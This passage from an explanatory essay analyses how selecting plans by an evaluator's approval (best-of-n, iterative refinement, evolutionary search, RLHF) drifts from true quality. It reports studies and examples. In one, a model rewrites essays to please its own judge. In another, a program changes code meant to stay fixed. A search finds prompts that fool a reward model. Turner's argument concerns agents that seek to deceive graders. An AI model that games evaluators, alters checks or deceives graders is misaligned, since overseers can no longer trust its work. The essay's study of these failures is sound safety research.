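| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas scored higher on all four ratings as proposals, but lower on all of them once the projects were finished. A funder who chose the group with the higher-rated proposals would therefore have chosen the group with the lower-rated projects.

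The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every rating. It is much less certain that the human ideas overtook them. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, the human projects were significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. But reviews of the same project reflect the same strengths and faults, so it is safer to average them and count each of the 43 projects once. None of the final differences is then significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

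A filter also has to choose among ideas from the same source, and the proposal scores were little help with this. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the work. For excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting once they were carried out. That result comes from only 24 AI ideas and could easily change in a larger sample.

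### Why the AI ideas fell further

One possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall on a second measurement. It is strongest when people pick items for their high scores, as in the winner's curse. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within topics rather than by score, but by chance they could still have included some AI ideas that reviewers had scored too high.

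Luck could explain only part of the results in the table. On effectiveness, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and finished 0.66 points behind, so they fell by 1.83 points more. If the initial lead had been pure luck, its disappearance would account for about two-thirds of that difference. But the lead was highly significant (p = 0.001), so luck is unlikely to explain all of the lead.

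A different kind of selection did happen earlier, when the language model ranked its own pool of ideas. If the model and the human reviewers were impressed by the same things, the top-ranked ideas would be ones that both overrated. That would be an example of an approval filter going wrong. But perhaps the scores of ideas picked at random from the pool would have fallen just as far once the ideas were carried out. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to carry out some randomly chosen AI ideas, or compare winners from pools of different sizes. Si and colleagues didn't vary the number of candidates, so their result can't show whether more selection makes the gap larger.

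Reviewers of finished projects also complained about missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, experimental details that reviewers of proposals seldom discussed. Stricter standards may explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. But the human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so a general increase in strictness can't explain why the AI ideas scored lower on those criteria. Stricter reviewing could explain those drops only if it exposed more faults in the AI ideas, in which case the proposal scores had missed those faults.

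Some proposal reviewers scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that an idea was exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". In an invented example, plan A would be worth 90 points if it worked and has a 30% chance of working, while plan B would be worth 60 points and has an 80% chance. If a failed plan is worth nothing, plan A is worth 27 points on average and plan B is worth 48. An evaluator who assumes success would still pick plan A, and with more candidates to choose from would probably pick an even more ambitious plan with worse odds.

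Changes during the work explain only a little of the gap. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, mostly to datasets, models and other experimental details. The AI ideas were less realistic in one respect. Six of them called for human ratings of the results, which participants replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. A proposal reviewer had praised one idea's planned study with native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the project for leaving it out. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six ideas, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly further.

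The participants spent 94 hours on average on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, so they might also have put less effort into the AI ideas. However, reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and for code quality (3.58 out of 5 in both). The people with AI ideas also reported knowing their topics slightly better. They may have stopped sooner because they could see the method wasn't working, in which case the shorter hours didn't cause the lower scores.

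All the ideas in this experiment concerned prompting techniques, which take few resources to test, and the model that wrote the AI ideas dates from 2024. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, found a similar weakness. AI agents read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the published papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. The human work had an advantage, since a published idea has normally held up in its own experiments. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, so the experts were predicting how well they would work.

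### Choosing a robot's next move

A simulated robot can carry out thousands of plans with few resources, so researchers can vary the number of candidates and observe the effect. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in their study of best-of-n selection for robot actions. Their generator, a model that controls a robot arm, proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements at each decision. A verifier simulates the next five steps of each sequence, scores it for safety and progress, and picks the sequence with the highest combined score. The robot performs those five steps, and then the process repeats.

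The researchers put errors into the verifier's simulation but left the robot's world unchanged. One version of the verifier misplaced objects at random, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In another, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in a third, too strongly. The tests covered 60 cases, such as placing an apple on a plate or moving objects close to a human hand, with ten runs per case. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule.

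Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. With 75 candidates and an accurate verifier, those figures improved to 49.8% and 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, they averaged 47.0% and 9.1%. Selection still helped, but the verifiers' errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in rule-breaking. An office that measured only how often its plans succeeded would have missed most of the effect of these errors.

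On some tasks, extra candidates made results worse. When the tasks involved working near people at the highest difficulty level, and the verifier's simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and rule-breaking rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the fall in safe completion amounts to six runs. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group of tasks after seeing the results, which makes a chance fluctuation more likely. In a larger comparison with 18 runs per case, they saw a similar fall, from 77% to 64%.

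That decline isn't a clear example of overoptimization, because the verifier's average score for the chosen actions also fell. A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks is a better example. With the verifier that misplaced objects, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the average approval score from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score for the same actions fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

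The number of candidates is also an incomplete measure of selection, because the robot chooses repeatedly during each run. A run can last 200 steps, so the robot may choose among 75 candidates up to 40 times. If each choice had a 0.5% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 40 independent choices would be 18%. A transport office that approves a plan in many small stages faces a similar problem, although it can notice a mistake after one stage and correct it before the next.

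### Unsafe actions that look safe

The robot can end up with an unsafe action in two ways. The verifier may predict the danger but still accept the action because it makes so much progress. This depends on how much weight safety gets, and can happen even when the verifier is accurate. The verifier may also fail to predict the danger, which Khattar and colleagues call a missed unsafe choice.

One protection is to discard every action that the verifier rates unsafe before choosing among the rest. The researchers tested this rule on saved decisions from the verifier that misplaced objects. The number of unsafe choices it missed rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of that increase may come from how they counted, because they left out decisions at which the verifier rated no action safe. There were 268 of these with 5 candidates and none with 75. Either way, a larger set is more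 likely to include an unsafe action that the verifier rates safe.

Missed unsafe choices also became more common with the other two faulty verifiers, rising from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. The safety rule couldn't have prevented any of these, because it excludes only actions that the verifier predicts are unsafe. If the verifier predicts that the action with the highest progress score is safe, the robot still chooses it.

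The same is true of a checklist for bus plans. If the evaluator wrongly believes that a junction can handle two more routes, an instruction to reject unsafe plans won't remove a plan that depends on that belief. Removing it takes information the evaluator doesn't have, such as a traffic count or a second opinion from someone who makes different mistakes.

### Softer selection and new weights for the robot

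Since the top score is often too high, Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection, which chooses each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × score/σ), where σ is the typical spread of scores among candidates at one decision. When β is zero, all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows, the method approaches best-of-n. They tried four values of β with 75 candidates. The table compares best-of-n with the most successful soft setting for each faulty verifier.

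| Verifier's error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Rules broken, best-of-75 | Rules broken, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaces objects | 44.5% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 9.5% | 7.2% |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Each soft figure is the best of several settings, so it is likely to be biased upward, and with 600 runs per setting the margin of error is about three points. Two soft results also exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with an accurate verifier. Even the accurate verifier evaluates only the next five steps, so a little randomness may help the robot for reasons unrelated to the verifier's mistakes.

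Soft selection did not help much on the difficult tasks near people, where the decline had been worst. It gave 34 safe completions in 50 runs, compared with 35 for best-of-n, although it reduced the number of runs with broken rules from nine to six.

The other remedy was to change the balance between safety and progress. The researchers fitted new weights for each faulty verifier, using saved decisions whose accurate scores they knew, and combined these weights with soft selection. On the same difficult tasks, this raised safe completions to 43 out of 50, and only two runs broke rules.

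The improvement didn't extend to the full set of tasks. Compared with soft selection using the original weights, the new weights raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm was too strong. When it was too weak, they reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and increased rule-breaking from 3.2% to 5.1%. With misplaced objects, the fitting procedure gave safety no weight. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but rule-breaking also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same cases used for the test.

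A transport office would struggle to copy this method because fitting the weights requires accurate scores for the rejected candidates as well as the chosen one. A simulator can supply those scores by replaying the same moment 75 times, but the office sees only the results of the plan it carried out.

### How well evaluators judge proposals

Researchers deliberately put errors in the robot's verifier. For written proposals, we need to know how good the available evaluators are without added errors. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with AI safety experience to score 135 proposals for experiments in their field, then tested whether language models preferred the same ones.

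A model had also approved these proposals before the researchers compared them. For each research question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals, and several rounds of best-of-n selection and a check for variety reduced them to three. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The selection probably contributed to the low agreement by removing the proposals that were easiest to reject.

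It helped when the researchers talked through their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When they were then strongly confident in a judgement, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the world, such as how widely a technique would work. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, and 17% came from misreading the proposal. Rereading can fix a misreading, but a disagreement about whether a technique will work may last until someone tries it.

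To test the models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as that researcher in an estimated 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher in 60%, and the worst in about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most models were indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

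Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall figure of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Those pairs are the closest to the transport office's situation, in which every plan addresses the same goal. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the question, whereas the researchers had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. An office that cares about whether a plan fits the stated goal might prefer the models' choices.

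The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, but the other models did not improve consistently.

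Even 77% would only measure agreement between experts, since nobody has carried out these proposals. In the study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers as a group preferred the AI ideas until they saw the results. A model trained to match expert preferences could learn the same mistake.

When plans are easy to try out, they can be selected by their results instead of by an evaluator's approval. At Anthropic, AI agents that look for ways to correct faults in other models propose a method, spend about 30 minutes training a model with it and then measure the outcome on safety benchmarks. The method is judged by its benchmark results, so a persuasive description doesn't help. Repeated attempts can still favour methods that work better on the benchmark than on the real problem, so the researchers also need to check each fix on other kinds of cases. The transport office could similarly test a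 timetable on one route for a month, but it can't test a tram tunnel before deciding to dig it.

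## What changes when the generator adapts to the evaluator?

A fixed generator exploits the evaluator's mistakes only by chance. If one in 10,000 of its plans contains an accounting trick that fools the evaluator, that rate stays the same however often the trick has worked.

Many systems let the generator adapt. The transport office might send the best plans back to the generator with comments and ask for better versions. A trick that scored well in one draft is then more likely to appear in the next. Or the office might train the generator on the plans it approved, and the generator could then use the trick in other tasks, such as next year's school bus plan.

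Feedback can give the generator far more information about the evaluator than selection can. A commenter on Drexler's post about the open agency model calculated that choosing one of four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits about the evaluator's preferences. If the generator wrote the same number of proposals two at a time and learned which of each pair the evaluator preferred, the choices could convey two billion bits. The commenter therefore recommended feedback over selection, but the evaluator's choices also reflect its mistakes, so feedback conveys more information about those too.

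### Repeated rounds of selection

Several small rounds of selection can be as selective as one very large round. With best-of-16, the winner falls below quantile u with probability u¹⁶. Suppose a second round draws 16 plans from the distribution of first-round winners. All of them fall below u with probability (u¹⁶)¹⁶, or u²⁵⁶, the same as with best-of-256. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that m rounds of best-of-n are as selective as one round with nᵐ candidates. Three rounds of 16 are therefore equivalent to best-of-4096 and apply 7.3 nats of selection pressure, compared with 1.8 for a single round of 16.

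If the accounting trick always earns the top score, it appears in 0.16% of first-round winners, 2.5% of second-round winners, 34% of third-round winners and nearly all fourth-round winners.

Each further round needs 16 new plans that the evaluator rates as highly as the previous round's winners. With a fixed generator, each first-round winner takes 16 drafts, so three full rounds take 4,096 drafts, as many as a single round of 4,096. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by training the generator to imitate the distribution of winners, so that one new draft scores like the best of 16 old ones. They then repeat the process with the new generator, using as few as two candidates per round. Twelve rounds of two are as selective as one round of 4,096. With small rounds, developers don't have to choose a large n in advance, but the selection pressure still accumulates, and they have to decide when to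 stop.

Revising a winner without training usually gives something in between. In the invented example below, scores follow a normal distribution. Each revision keeps 80% of the previous winner's lead over the average plan, and random changes keep the overall spread of scores the same.

| What happens in rounds two and three | Drafts | Average winning score, in standard deviations above the mean | Equivalent single round |
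|---|---|---|---|
| The generator starts afresh, and the office keeps the best plan overall | 48 | 2.23 | 48 candidates |
| The generator revises the last winner | 48 | 3.04 | about 500 |
| The office first trains the generator to match the winners | 48, plus those used in training | 3.63 | 4,096 |

The gain from revising depends on how much the revisions differ. If each revision keeps 99% of the winner's lead and changes little else, the final score averages 2.23, no better than the best of 48 fresh plans.

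The nᵐ rule also requires the evaluator to score plans the same way every time. If its errors vary randomly between readings, a bad plan that was overrated in the first round has to be overrated again in the second, so repeated rounds favour true quality more than the rule implies. Repeated rounds don't correct errors that recur on every reading. The rule also doesn't set an upper limit, because a generator that reads detailed comments can write plans it would never have produced without them.

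### Essays that a model revised for its own approval

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback can make approval diverge from quality without any training. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. A language model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times.

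The researchers varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 series of essays for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4. They recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody rated two essays from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising, but the human scores for depth, detail and style either stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the later rounds.

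When Pan and colleagues had the same model score the essays without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that the model could judge the essays reasonably well and that the shared history distorted its scores. The gap between model and human scores appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, though a test with only 23 starting essays could have missed a small one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model given the same history in both roles misreads the rubric the same way in each, so the author's edits move towards what the judge overrates.

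The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. As a precaution, an office could still have someone who hasn't seen the earlier drafts score the final plan.

Pan and colleagues also used no filter, so each rewrite replaced the previous version even if it was worse. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) tested what a filter adds. Without one, answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. When a judge kept only the rewrites it preferred and stopped once they no longer helped, later versions won more consistently. However, winning a comparison is a form of approval, so this result can't rule out the kind of drift that Pan and colleagues found.

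Refinement works best when the feedback points to a specific fault. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), most of the improvement came from the first revision, and results levelled off by the second or third. The gains were clear in mathematics, but on open-ended tasks scored by a language model, smaller models did not improve or got worse. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that after a few turns, vague feedback often stopped improving quality or lowered it, while specific requests reliably had the intended effect.

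Refinement can continue for longer when the feedback is a measured result. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models spent four hours improving programs and received an objective score after each attempt. Their average performance rose by more than 400 points, on a scale where the best model averaged 1,520. If its traffic simulation is accurate, the transport office should therefore get more from sending back the simulation's results than from asking for a more convincing plan.

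### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search repeats selection and revision many times. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs, uses language models to modify them, scores the results and feeds the best ones into later rounds. The language models don't change.

Evolutionary search can spread an evaluator's mistake. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of "parents" for the next round, so that its trick spreads through the population. All later programs can then build on a lucky exploit that would cause only one bad choice in best-of-n with a fixed generator.

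*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes such exploits as a frequent failure. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. An AI critic checked each user's setup for known loopholes before the search began. It caught common ones, but new exploits still often emerged during the search.

Researchers can fix one loophole and then find another. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searched for programs that decide what a language model keeps in its working memory. The evaluator didn't check whether a program stayed within its memory budget, and the search found one that exploited this. In another run, a program gained its score by changing code that was supposed to stay fixed, so the researchers discarded it and reported an earlier one.

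Learned evaluators have similar weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A reward model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search also found prompts that made the reward model label safe answers as unsafe, and it favoured those prompts. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

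The damage can also be milder. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The evolved designs showed smaller gains on test data than in their search scores, much as one would expect from the winner's curse.

One protection is to check candidates before using them to generate new ones. *Effective Harness Engineering* describes a system in which a separate AI agent reads the code of every program that passes evaluation and excludes suspected exploits from later rounds. This stops an exploit from spreading only if the agent detects it.

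These examples don't show that evolutionary search is worse than best-of-n with the same resources. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search while processing far less text. More rounds therefore don't always raise scores, and an office may do as well by asking for more independent plans.

### Training on approved plans

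Training makes the generator's adaptation last beyond a single task. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training for approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate. Developers can respond by updating the evaluator. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a small generator, smaller reward models as evaluators and a much larger reward model as the standard of true quality.

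In each of four rounds, the large model compared pairs of the generator's latest answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a new evaluator on these comparisons and then trained the generator to score well with it. After one round, quality collapsed once the generator's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10^87 candidates to reach that divergence, although KL figures for the two methods aren't directly comparable.

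Further rounds prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap between approval and quality, because each new evaluator learned from answers like those the previous one had overrated. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The most reliable method was to keep the comparisons from every round and restart the generator from its original version each time.

When the researchers instead continued training the latest generator, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization. Its average quality score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the evaluator had new data. If the transport office finds that its generator has learned to exploit the evaluator, the office should therefore go back to an earlier version instead of continuing to train the current one.

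Wolf and colleagues could get new comparisons from their standard of true quality in every round of the experiment, but the office would have to wait to see how its plans turned out. If it only collected more approvals from the same evaluator, the new data would contain the same mistakes as the old data.

### Turner and Shah on seeking approval

In these experiments, selection or training pushed the generator towards the evaluator's mistakes. A capable generator might also look for those mistakes deliberately. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this possibility in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* with an actor that proposes plans for making diamonds and a grader that rates them. If training succeeds in making the actor seek the highest possible grade rather than diamonds, the actor has a reason to search for plans that fool the grader.

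Turner compares a child who has learned to care about working hard with one who has learned to care about his mother's judgement that he works hard. Only the second child gains by deceiving her. Turner is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that they will not do so even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

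His argument concerns what the trained system is trying to achieve. He stresses that rewarding a system during training doesn't necessarily make the reward its goal. He also says that someone who thinks of a few plans, rates them and chooses the best is not a "grader-optimizer" in his sense. His main argument therefore doesn't cover a pipeline that samples plans from a generator that isn't trying to get a high grade.

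Turner also warns against any scheme in which people must correctly evaluate every plan an AI could come up with, because this makes the optimizer's curse as strong as possible. This warning does apply to best-of-n, and matters more as n grows.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Turner's post that giving an AI the right values directly runs a similar risk. In either design, people provide the information about what is good, and the process that turns that information into chosen plans can go wrong. A child meant to value hard work might instead learn to value difficult challenges, take ever harder courses and get worse grades. Trainers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones might produce an AI that wants pictures. Shah concludes that the human–AI system as a whole faces Goodhart problems under both designs.

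Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because an agent that cares about diamonds has no reason to look for ways to fool itself about them. He accepted another commenter's point that the agent can still make terrible mistakes, such as asking a friend to operate on its brain to improve its concentration. Shah maintained that an agent with the wrong values would pursue them just as hard.

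Turner makes a good case that a generator's aims matter, but his argument doesn't establish that training for approval produces a generator that seeks approval. If training does produce one, every candidate may be an attempt to fool the evaluator, and limiting the number of candidates offers little protection. Shah's reply shows that replacing the evaluator with trained-in values wouldn't automatically solve the problem, since people still need to judge accurately during training, but it doesn't show that an approval-seeking generator is safe.

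Shah also doubts that considering only two or three plans is inherently safer, because something had to select those plans in the first place. This concern applies to every sampling pipeline, and KL divergence from the base distribution doesn't capture that earlier selection. If the office asks for a single plan, best-of-n adds zero nats of pressure, but the generator may already have been trained for thousands of steps that rewarded approval.

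### Soares's objection to dividing the work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a different doubt in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), responding to Drexler's earlier proposal to divide AI into separate services. He expects that either the parts will be too limited to matter, or one of them will be intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself, though he cautions that he may have misunderstood the proposal. In an approval filter, the intelligent part would most likely be the generator, since it has to work out the plans.

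In Drexler's open agency model, arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles, including the generator's. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and he expects safety to come from separating the roles and giving the generator its goals only as prompts. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a system can be very good at planning without having goals of its own.

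Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that useful superhuman capability involves goal-directedness, because the system needs some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes. A good planner probably needs such a model, and if the model covered the evaluator's reactions, the generator could use it to exploit them. But the generator wouldn't necessarily do so, because a system can predict what an evaluator would approve without trying to get that approval.

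Soares's objection matters little for the bus plans, because a generator of ordinary ability can be useful there. It is more serious for tasks that people can't do themselves, because they may also be unable to check the plans. If a very capable generator puts the same hidden flaw in every plan, and the evaluator can't detect it, the office will approve a flawed plan however many candidates it asks for.

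## Does capping the number of candidates limit the divergence?

The simplest way to limit selection pressure is to generate fewer plans. A cap of 16 candidates limits the KL divergence of a single round to 1.84 nats, however good the evaluator is. Approval can still depart from true quality, because the cap protects mainly against rare mistakes.

### The bound on rare defects

Suppose the transport office's evaluator works well except in the top fraction δ of its scores, where some defect gives high marks to worthless plans. The defect matters only if at least one of the n plans lands in that top fraction. All n plans miss it with probability (1−δ)ⁿ. Gui and colleagues use this to bound how much the defect can change the winner's expected quality:

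change ≤ range × [1 − (1−δ)ⁿ] ≤ range × nδ,

where the range is the difference in quality between the best and worst possible plans. The table shows both limits for a defect in the top 0.1% of scores (δ = 0.001), with quality running from 0 to 100 points.

| Candidates | Exact limit on the change | Simple limit, range × nδ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 points | 1 point |
| 100 | 9.5 points | 10 points |
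| 1,000 | 63 points | 100 points |

The simple limit is accurate while nδ is small. At 1,000 candidates it equals the whole range of quality, so it rules nothing out. The exact limit is lower, at 63 points, but that still allows a large divergence.

A cap reduces this risk much more than it reduces the benefit of selection. If scores are normally distributed, cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 keeps nearly half of the winner's lead over the average score, while the chance of picking a candidate from the defective 0.1% falls from 63% to 1%.

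The bound is less reassuring if a bad plan can do enormous harm. If the worst plan would lose 10,000 points instead of 100, ten candidates still allow an expected loss of about 100 points. A cap also can't reduce the chance of choosing a defective plan below 0.1%, the chance that a single random plan is defective. More generally, best-of-n makes any given plan at most n times as likely to be chosen as a single draw would, so the expected harm is at most n times that of a random plan. Quantilizers are designed to give this kind of guarantee.

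For common mistakes the bound is nearly useless. If the defect covers the top third of scores, nδ reaches 1 with only three candidates.

### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

The office rarely knows δ, so it needs some other way to choose the cap. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which estimates the turning point from a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. For best-of-n it has four steps:

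1. Collect a sample of plans, each with an approval score and a true quality.
2. Replace each approval score with its quantile u in the sample.
3. For a trial value of n, multiply each plan's true quality by (1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ and add up the results. The sum estimates how fast the winner's expected quality is rising with n.
4. Adjust n until the sum is zero, then round to the nearest whole number.

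The multiplier in step 3 is negative for plans below quantile e^(−1/n) and positive for plans above it, because a larger n moves probability from the lower group to the upper one. At n = 10 the dividing line is quantile 0.905. The sum is positive if the plans above the line are sufficiently better than those below it.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up quality curve that peaks at the 92nd percentile of approval scores and drops to zero at the very top. On a scale where the best possible output has quality 1, their formula gives an average quality of 0.19 for a random output. The average rises to 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. HedgeTune correctly finds the number of candidates that gives the highest average.

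Real samples are harder to work with because the estimate depends on a few plans near the top. Whether to go beyond 64 candidates depends on how plans above the 0.985 quantile compare with those just below it, and a sample of 500 plans has only about eight above it.

A sum of zero can also mark a low point in quality. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, used them to select among up to 12,600 answers per prompt, and measured quality with a larger reward model. In some runs quality fell from the start, so the best n was 1. In others it fell or stayed flat at low and middling n and then rose. In those runs a small cap would be a poor choice, and the n at which the slope is zero could be the worst one. The office should therefore also check the estimated quality at smaller and larger values of n.

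Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply the true quality scores if people can't. HedgeTune would then find the point where the stronger model's approval starts to fall. If both models overrate the same plans, that point may come too late or not at all.

### Caps tested on held-out data

The cap that scores best on a small sample may do so by luck, just as a plan can. Gui and colleagues guard against this by choosing the cap on one half of the labelled data and measuring its benefit on the other half, then swapping the halves.

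They applied this to the 65 combinations of task and reward model described earlier, with 32 answers per prompt. On the first half of the data, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. If so, they picked the cap between 1 and 32 that gave the most correct answers on that half. Otherwise they kept all 32 answers.

This raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. In the six combinations with bad top scores across the full data, the average gain was 9.2 points. Those six account for practically all of the overall gain, so the average gain in the other 59 was close to zero.

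The 9.2 points are mixed evidence for caps, because most of the gain came from switching selection off. For four of the six reward models, correctness was highest with a single candidate, and their measured gains match those from a cap of 1, which means taking the generator's first answer and ignoring the evaluator. These four models accounted for over four-fifths of the total gain. When the first extra candidate already lowers correctness, no larger cap fixes the problem, and the office needs a better evaluator.

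Ordinary ranking accuracy, the share of right–wrong pairs that a reward model orders correctly, predicted the risk about as well as the special test of the top four answers. Gui and colleagues compared cases where a cap clearly helped with cases where it didn't. When one of each was picked at random, the top-four test gave a higher risk for the case where the cap helped 98.3% of the time, and ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time. Only 9 of the 130 halves showed a clear benefit, too few to tell which measure is better. An office that already tests its evaluator on pairs can therefore use the result as a first warning, though such a test can't detect a flaw confined to the top 0.1%.

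The right cap also depends on the generator. With the Eurus reward model, correctness was lower at 32 candidates than at the best number of candidates, by 1.1 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and by 17.8 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. An office that changed its generator would have to choose the cap again.

### How the cap should grow with the training data

Aouad and colleagues proposed a scaling law in September 2026 that links the useful number of candidates to the amount of data used to train the evaluator. Under this law, the gain from selection grows roughly with the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, the training data limit the gain.

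The fuller version replaces M with pM, where p is the fraction of all possible answers that is relevant to one prompt. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the two terms are equal at about

n = e·p·M ≈ 2.7·p·M.

The ceiling on n therefore grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the gain grows far more slowly. With p = 1%, increasing the data from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the ceiling from about 2,700 candidates to 270,000, but raises the limit on the gain by only 29%.

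The safe number of candidates may be much lower than this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with a well-chosen set of comparisons, gains of this kind are achievable until K reaches about log(p√(2M)), which is only about 11 candidates for 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%. They do not establish whether more candidates help between 11 and 2,700.

The experiments support the predicted growth in gains, but they did not test whether the formula predicts the best number of candidates. The fraction p, the share of possible plans relevant to a given task, is an idealisation that an office has no obvious way to measure. If the office had 300 comparisons between past plans and guessed that a tenth of the possible plans were relevant to each new task, the formula would give a ceiling of about 80 candidates. That estimate might justify rejecting a proposal to generate 1,000 candidates, but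 it would not justify believing that 80 is safe.

### When true outcomes are scarce

HedgeTune and the held-out test both require a measure of the candidates' true quality. Programmers can get one by running tests, but the transport office sees results only for the plans it carried out, nearly all of which had won the selection.

It would also need many results. Suppose 60% of plans succeed when the office chooses from 10 candidates and 55% succeed when it chooses from 100. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting that difference takes about 1,500 completed plans at each setting.

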